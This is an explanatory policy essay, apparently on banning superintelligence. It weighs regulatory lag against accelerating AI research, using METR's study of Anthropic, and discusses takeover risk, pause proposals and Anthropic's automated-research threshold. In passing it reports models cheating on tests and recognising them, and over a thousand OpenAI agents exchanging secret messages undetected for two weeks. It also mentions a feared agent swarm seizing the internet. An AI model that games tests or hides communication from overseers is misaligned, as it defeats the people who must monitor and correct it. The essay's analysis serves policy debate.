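At triple speed, superintelligence arrives about a month before the rule takes effect. With this distance and lag, there is no warning at speeds above about 2.7 times the old pace. Doubling the speed removes 80% of the warning because courts and regulators don't get faster when the research does.

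### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the current speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes data on separate stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

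METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not test the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and worked from records and interviews.

METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models that Anthropic never released were dated by when most employees could start using them. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was progressing about as much in one year as it previously had in two.

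That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

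METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. In the warning-time example, that range runs from more than nine months of warning to none.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI R&D automation accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

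So far, AI mostly helps people do the research. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could do so soon. AI can speed up research a lot without full autonomy. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. A law that applied only when AI improved itself with no human help would not have covered any of the past year's acceleration.

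The study's biggest gap is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. He may well be right, but redactions like these would be a serious problem for a ban. The public most needs the evidence that a racing company most wants to keep from its rivals, so a regulator would need a legal right to see it.

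METR disclosed other weaknesses as well:

- Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.
- One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
- Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already score near the maximum.
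- The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.
- METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

The study also gives some idea of how long the lag might be. In August 2026, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of its report, the company called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

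That review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date in question, which is about 40% of the nine-month lag in the example. It was only a published opinion, and nobody had the power to order anything based on it. METR also had unusually good access. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

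### Whether the acceleration will compound

The formula for warning time assumes that AI progresses at a constant speed, but AI that does AI research could keep increasing that speed. If each improvement made the next one come sooner, the result could be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months.

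The warning would be much shorter if the speedup compounded. Suppose progress in the example starts at twice the old pace and doubles in speed again over the next year. The two years of progress would then take about nine months, and after the lag only a few days of warning would remain.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If the growth in training compute stays the same, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (This is what one gets if methods supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress.)

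Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She writes that if a speed-up of this size compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

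Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach similar dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They run the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. From METR's figures, they calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had predicted less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

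All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such AI comes close to the 2025 statement's description of superintelligence.

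Their methods give fairly similar dates, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but the forecasts are not independent. METR's report was the largest single influence on them, so if it were wrong, they would all be wrong. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

There are good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that new ideas still need cluster time, electricity and clean data, so faster engineers will mostly end up waiting for hardware. METR's estimate already includes any such delays up to October 2026, because it measures how much the models improved. O’Shei's argument therefore casts more doubt on further acceleration than on the doubling itself. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according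 to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but readers can't check that finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. A company whose researchers had become far more productive would want to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be below 50%.

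Tadepalli is reasoning from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which isn't the same as evidence that it did so. If he's right, the current speed is the same, and so is the warning time at that speed. But further acceleration would need many more chips, so he favours rules on R&D compute.

Researchers' own reports are weaker evidence. In February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimate was four times as productive. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

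In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted the size of the earlier numbers because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In that study, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR (2026) found that newer tools do speed developers up, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because some developers refused to take part or left out some of their work.

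Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He looked at the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure, about 12 minutes by Naam's numbers, also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

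Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. AI that reliably handles only short tasks can still speed up research if research includes enough of those tasks. But slow growth on real work is a good reason not to assume that two more years of benchmark progress would produce superintelligence, so the distance in the formula may be much longer than it looks.

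Progress has also changed pace before for other reasons. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an earlier acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of its four metrics, the trend was about two to three times as steep for these models as for others, while the fourth showed no acceleration. The group could not isolate the cause because several things changed in the same few months.

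The doubling seems more likely than not to be real, at least for well-specified tasks, but superintelligence within a year depends on several further assumptions that could easily be wrong. Someone drafting a ban doesn't have to settle this debate, because a ban that only works at the old pace is a poor safeguard if progress could realistically be three times as fast.

### When the replies work

Supporters of a ban can answer that the law could include a safety margin and stop developers before they reach superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to build nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium, so a state can legally get quite close to a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added a margin by limiting enrichment to 3.67%, when a weapon needs about 90%, and the stockpile to 300 kilograms. The US government estimated that this would lengthen the time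 Iran needed to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

Negotiators could make that calculation because the physics of enrichment is well understood and inspectors can count centrifuges, but there is no equally reliable basis for calculating a margin in AI. The necessary margin also grows with the speed of research, so one that seemed generous in 2025 could be too small a year later. It equals the speed of research multiplied by the sum of the warning time and the lag. To get one year of warning with a nine-month lag, a government needs a margin of 1.75 years of progress at the old pace, 3.5 years at double speed and 5.25 years at triple speed.

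A margin works if the regulator can observe the earlier line, and if the distance between the two lines is large compared with both the error in the tests and the speed of research. Developers will still race to the earlier line, but they'll be further from the danger when they reach it. If the lines are three standard errors apart, the chance that at least one of five developers crosses the dangerous one by mistake falls to about 0.7%, under the same assumptions as before. But a wide margin also forbids AI that isn't superintelligent, so the ban starts to resemble a pause.

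A ban can also deter investment. Investors who believe that no company will ever be allowed to sell superintelligence have less reason to fund projects that make sense only as steps towards it. This works best on spending that has no other use, such as a laboratory set up purely to build superintelligence, and much less well on chips, data and general research, which also earn money from legal products. AI R&D automation is especially hard to deter because it helps a developer build better legal models long before it produces anything illegal.

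Investors also have to believe that the ban will last. A company just below the line would have a head start once the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting the ban were met, so investors who expected that to happen soon would still pay to get a company close to the line. Deterrence is therefore strongest when the ban seems likely to last longer than investors are willing to wait and the penalties are large enough to matter to companies of this size.

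Lawmakers could instead start with a narrow ban and tighten it as evidence comes in. Nobody would then give up useful AI because of a danger that might turn out to be remote, and the approach works if progress is slow or the regulator is quick. But lawmakers should be careful about counting on slow progress, because some recent forecasts seem to have been too low. In July 2026 METR (2026) guessed that AI might double the overall speed of Anthropic's research "in the next year or so", and by November it thought something close to this had probably happened. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

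Shortening the lag would help more reliably than lengthening the distance. At triple speed, an extra year of distance adds only four months of warning, while each month cut from the lag adds a full month at any speed. If the lag in the example fell from nine months to three, the warning at triple speed would come five months before the line is reached instead of one month after.

To get the lag that low, the regulator would need continuous access to unreleased models and unredacted data, and the power to stop a project before a court case ends. The statute could also set the tighter limits in advance, to take effect automatically when measured progress passes a stated speed. Otherwise the legislature would have to pass a new law during the acceleration, while companies that had already built the models and customers who had started to rely on them lobbied against it.

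## Stopping well before superintelligence: the arguments and the replies

A ban with a wide enough safety margin also stops models that nobody would call superintelligent. Some people want that result for its own sake, and would halt the training of ever larger and stronger frontier models either now or well before anyone could build superintelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for about two decades. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Four MIRI staff members wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit each training run to about a third of the compute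 used for DeepSeek-V3, making it illegal to train another such model.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, would stop later, at about AGI, which is still well short of superintelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow strong systems that lack at least one of the three, such as AlphaFold, which is superhuman at its one task but isn't general.

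### The arguments for stopping early

The simplest argument is that continued scaling carries a substantial chance of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which nobody could undo. Its proponents add that societies don't knowingly accept risks of this size from other technologies, and conclude that developers should stop scaling until the risk is much smaller. The argument doesn't require extinction to be nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims it is. The MIRI paper treats a 10% chance as more than enough, and points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

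The evidence for the 10% is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI paper cites, 38% of researchers at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most of them therefore gave a lower figure, but the argument would hold even if the risk were much lower than 10%. A bigger weakness is that the argument shows only that the risk is too high, not that an early halt would reduce it. If researchers learned nothing during the halt, the world would take the same risk later.

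MIRI argues against trying to stop at the last safe moment, because the field can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Overshooting is also hard to correct, since once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who trains new ones. The limit should therefore be lower than anyone's best guess of where the danger starts. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning in their book to suggest that nobody should hold more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring.

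Taken alone, this argument would also have justified stopping in 2019, when nobody knew how dangerous the next model would be either. A drafter needs evidence of what is safe, and the best available is probably experience. If millions of people have used a model for a year without a catastrophe, it's unlikely to cause one through ordinary use, though someone could still find a new way to misuse it. That supports a freeze near the level of models already in wide use. To justify a much lower limit, MIRI needs the further premise that better methods will let developers get more out of the same computing power each year.

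The argument from AI R&D automation goes like this:

1. AI that can do most AI research will greatly speed up progress.
2. That progress could lead from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years.
3. Governments may need at least that long to notice and respond.
4. Developers must therefore stop before AI can do most AI research.

METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence for the first premise. The second depends on whether the speed-up compounds, which is still uncertain. The third seems likely at current speeds, given how slowly legislatures work.

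The MIRI paper cites median forecasts of between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research. In 2026 AI can't yet do that without people, but it already speeds up the whole process. MIRI says that once AI can substantially automate AI development, rules have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, because the AI could find better algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. A pause drafted now that stopped only training would leave developers free to use their existing models for algorithm research during the pause, then apply the results as soon as it ended.

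Cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance and job loss can all come from AI long before it reaches superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence does little about them. A halt to scaling would at least stop the underlying abilities from growing. The MIRI paper invites people who don't worry about losing control of AI to support a halt for these reasons.

A ban on superintelligence would not have applied to OpenAI's accident in the summer of 2026, for example, because the agents involved were nowhere near superintelligent. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the economic damage minimal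 but worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

However, a halt would not prevent this kind of harm from existing models. Companies could go on replacing workers with them, and criminals could go on using those they can already get. Lawmakers can also deal with misuse more directly, for instance by requiring safeguards or making developers liable. The MIRI paper accepts that humanity would probably survive these harms. They add to the case for a halt, but on their own they seem too small to justify stopping all frontier training.

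### What a halt would do to safety research

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, published one of the best-known essays against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, in September 2023. Belrose argued that researchers make progress on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) by trying methods on real models and seeing what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general model worth studying. They did mostly theoretical work, much of it at MIRI, and Belrose thought it had achieved very little. A pause would put the field back in much the same position. (Belrose also expected a sudden jump in ability when the pause ended, a problem known as overhang.)

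Three years later, Amodei agreed that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks slowing down makes sense in 2026, because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. An extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. Amodei wants slower progress rather than a halt to training, but his argument considerably weakens Belrose's objection to a halt.

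Supporters of a halt can also reply that researchers could still study all the existing models, which they are far from understanding. That is only a partial answer, since some safety research needs new training runs. Testing whether a different training method produces a more honest frontier model requires training a frontier model with it, which MIRI's limit would forbid. A law could exempt safety experiments, but developers would then have a strong incentive to call their next model a safety experiment.

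The deeper disagreement is about problems that researchers haven't seen yet. Belrose's trial and error works if each problem first appears in a mild form that people can study and survive. MIRI expects far harder problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. So far the evidence seems to fit Belrose's view better, because models cheated on tests and learned to recognise them while they were still too weak to do much damage. But we would also expect to see this before a problem of the kind MIRI fears, so it can't settle the disagreement.

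Strong models might also do the safety research themselves, and an early halt would give up that help. OpenAI had a team, since disbanded, that aimed to automate this research, and doing so is a major aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers. MIRI replies that the first AI able to do such work may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that AI which is good enough may not be trustworthy. The worry about trust seems more serious, because people would have to judge the work of a system whose honesty was in doubt. It matters less where a result is easy to check, as with a computer-checked proof in mathematics, but few claims about how an AI will behave in a new situation are that easy to check.

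### Whether to save the pause for later

If researchers learn more from stronger models, and governments will accept only one pause of limited length, it seems sensible to save it until just before models become dangerous. But nobody knows when that will be, so waiting risks starting the pause too late.

A toy model shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose the first dangerous model is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten generations, and causes a catastrophe if it arrives before the pause. If the pause comes in time, its chance of success depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they have. In one version, researchers need strong models, and the chance of success rises evenly from 10% for a pause before the first new generation to 100% for a pause before the tenth. In the other, researchers can already learn a lot from today's models, and the chance rises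 from 55% to 100%. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that the pause comes in time multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds.

| Pause before generation | Chance that it comes in time | Good outcome if research needs strong models | Good outcome if today's models teach a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 24% | 52% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 8 | 30% | 24% | 27% |
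| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, and real governments could pause more than once. Still, the best time to pause is about halfway through in the first version and immediately in the second. Waiting until the last moment makes sense only for someone confident about when the danger will start. If everyone knew it would start with the tenth generation, a pause just before that would always succeed.

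If Amodei is right about how much can be learned from current models, 2026 is closer to the right-hand column than 2023 was, and the case for waiting is weaker. The MIRI paper adds two practical reasons to act early: AI chips spread to more places every year, and governments that come to see the military value of superintelligence may build secret facilities for it.

### The benefits that a halt would delay

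In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is the good AI could do. In his September essay, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on this view people will die because of a delay. He mentioned that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

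About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose a halt delays AI by a year and, very generously, that AI would have prevented every death in that year. The halt would still save more lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion). If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a cut of about 0.08 points would be enough. This rough calculation counts only people alive today and leaves out any benefit of AI other than preventing deaths.

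So the lost benefits are a decisive objection only for someone who thinks that the risk is tiny or that a halt would hardly reduce it. Amodei gives reasons of this kind too. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would build it first. The worry about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a halt that those states also observe, which is what MIRI proposes. The MIRI paper accepts that its proposed agreement gives up useful abilities, but the agreement would keep current AI in use and make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

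### Company promises to stop at a stated ability

A middle course is to continue for now and promise to stop when a model reaches a particular ability. Several companies have made such promises, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes three of them. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and the necessary safeguards were not in place. In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models outpaced its safeguards.

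The press release announcing a bill to restrict these companies says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its work after the accident, but a promise of this kind is supposed to take effect before an accident happens.

The companies also choose which AI abilities would make them stop, and they can choose ones that arrive very late. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 required a halt only for abilities that it classed as critical. For AI research, one of its examples was AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. At that pace, two years of progress would take less than five months, while the example in the previous section assumed that governments would need nine months to react.

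In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge had not yet been tested. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

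*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old promise was therefore never as firm as it sounded. Anthropic's reasoning may well be right for a single company, but competition is the main reason anyone wants a commitment to stop, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close can't replace a law that binds all of them.

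### Anthropic's threshold and what happened when it was met

Anthropic's policy still contains a threshold for automated research, even though the pledge to pause has gone. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

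- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It's plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The policy gives an example of what doubling means. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the combined effect is equivalent to nine times as much computing power. At double the rate, the combined factor would be 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 27, which is three years of improvement in one year and in line with Cotra's estimate.

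Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version no longer covers cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering this part of the threshold, as long as total progress didn't accelerate. The company wants to detect the beginning of recursive self-improvement but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

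Anthropic's view of whether it had met the threshold changed within two weeks, in documents it filed to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, compares the three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already missed one and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

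Four days later Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Cotra's reading of the policy seems right. METR's main published figure was slightly less than double, but a doubling that Anthropic expects also counts under the policy, and AI's role in it only has to be plausible. It's less clear when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed it, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On 9 November Anthropic also said, with some uncertainty, that Claude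 Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. That statement was about one model, so it doesn't contradict the next day's filing, which was about where the research was heading.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's determination, because its forecasts for future models are among the evidence that it redacted from METR's report. One reason to want a check is that METR found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

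Under the policy, Anthropic's plan at the threshold has five parts. It will:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess the alignment of its models systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
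- become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders in its reward programme put together;
- publish risk reports on this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had finished one of these, the jailbreak goal, before it announced that it had met the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' attempts to get around its safeguards against biological weapons. The listed precautions are all useful, but none requires the company to stop or slow its training.

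The policy does commit Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed, or will soon develop, a model that crosses the threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

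Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that supporters of an early halt fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic may well be in that position, even though *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as currently winning the AI race, which might suggest that it has the lead the first promise requires. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen "across the industry". If he believes that, it's hard to see how his company could have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

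Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially a company that is about to sell shares. Anthropic's filing gives him some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the October version to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a threshold for recursive self-improvement warns about what the company most needs to achieve, and even a sincere management would find it hard to stop there.

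Amodei doesn't propose to leave the matter to companies either. In his November essay, he called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legislature could start from Anthropic's threshold, but it would have to let someone outside the company, with access to the unredacted evidence, decide whether a developer has met it. It would also have to add an order to stop, which Anthropic's policy lacks. If the order applied to every developer, Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone would no longer hold, at least within the countries the law covered.

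## Deciding what stays lawful

Whoever drafts a ban or pause has to decide which AI work stays lawful. Supporters of a superintelligence ban think it would allow much more of the useful work in AI than a training pause would. Tegmark, for instance, wants companies to keep building tools like AlphaFold and refrain only from building superintelligence.

### Five activities under three restrictions

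The comparison below covers the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and the strict compute cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The cap prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and does not restrict smaller runs.

| Activity | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Strict compute cap |
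|---|---|---|---|
| Using today's models | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| Fine-tuning them | Permitted in general; undecided if the result is stronger than GPT-4 | Permitted | Depends on the size of the run |
| Training a narrow scientific model | Permitted; undecided if it took more computing power than GPT-4 | Permitted | Depends on the size of the run, with exceptions for safe specialised AI |
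| Training the next general model | Forbidden for at least six months | Permitted below superintelligence; undecided if the developer means it as a step towards superintelligence | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Publishing research on training methods | Permitted | Undecided | Restricted where it would advance frontier AI |

All three let people go on using the models they have. But the Future of Life Institute promised this only for systems "already placed in the market", and its demand covered only training. Neither the promise nor the demand would cover a model that a company had finished training but not released. That gap matters more now that developers keep strong models for internal use. A company that expected a pause would also hurry to finish training such a model.

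Fine-tuning is harder to classify. The FAQ's wording would let a company fine-tune GPT-4 freely, because the model doesn't get larger, but the letter's wording would require the company to stop if the result was "more powerful". The letter also encouraged labs to make existing systems more accurate, which is often the purpose of fine-tuning, so it presumably wasn't meant to stop most fine-tuning.

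A compute cap needs a rule about where the count starts. If it includes the original training, nobody could fine-tune a model that was already over the limit. If it starts from zero, a developer could do a lot of further training without asking anyone. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, on about 1.7 billion more tokens, the equivalent of more than ten thousand books.

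Narrow models can also be large. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale trained its biggest protein model, ESM3, with just over 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. A pause on runs larger than GPT-4's would therefore have allowed it, but under the strict cap it would have needed one of the exceptions for specialised AI. A smaller protein model would still need approval if it took more than 10²² FLOP, and under the MIRI paper's proposal, inspectors would check that such runs use only approved methods. A biologist with a new training method could therefore face restrictions well below the cap's upper limit.

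The letter would not have restricted publishing, since the FAQ ruled out a ban on all AI research. It's unclear whether "development of superintelligence" in the 2025 statement includes research. A company that assembles a superintelligent system is clearly developing it, but an academic who publishes a better training method might be too, if superintelligence later turns out to depend on that method. MIRI's proposal settles the question by restricting such research, though its authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

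So the letter and the statement clearly differ on only one of the five activities, training the next general model. (The letter's threshold, GPT-4, is out of date because small models that anyone can download now outperform it. A new pause would presumably start from the best models then available.) The ban's advantage over a pause is therefore roughly the value of the general models that developers could train before reaching superintelligence. That advantage would be small if narrow tools could do the same work.

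### OpenAI's protein designs

Protein design is a good test of whether they can, because AlphaFold is the standard example of a useful tool that isn't general. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Designers often use one specialised model to invent a shape, another to choose a chain that should fold into it, and a third to predict whether the result will work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that general-purpose models could do some of this work by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. The five targets were the human proteins PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A.

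For IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). After GPT-6.2 had designed the shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026).

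OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and found evidence that 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Of these, 18 were for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. The claim that the method works across all five targets therefore depends on a single design for TrkA.

凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of targets. Specialised models also helped to produce both figures, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-6.2 alone performs against a specialised model.

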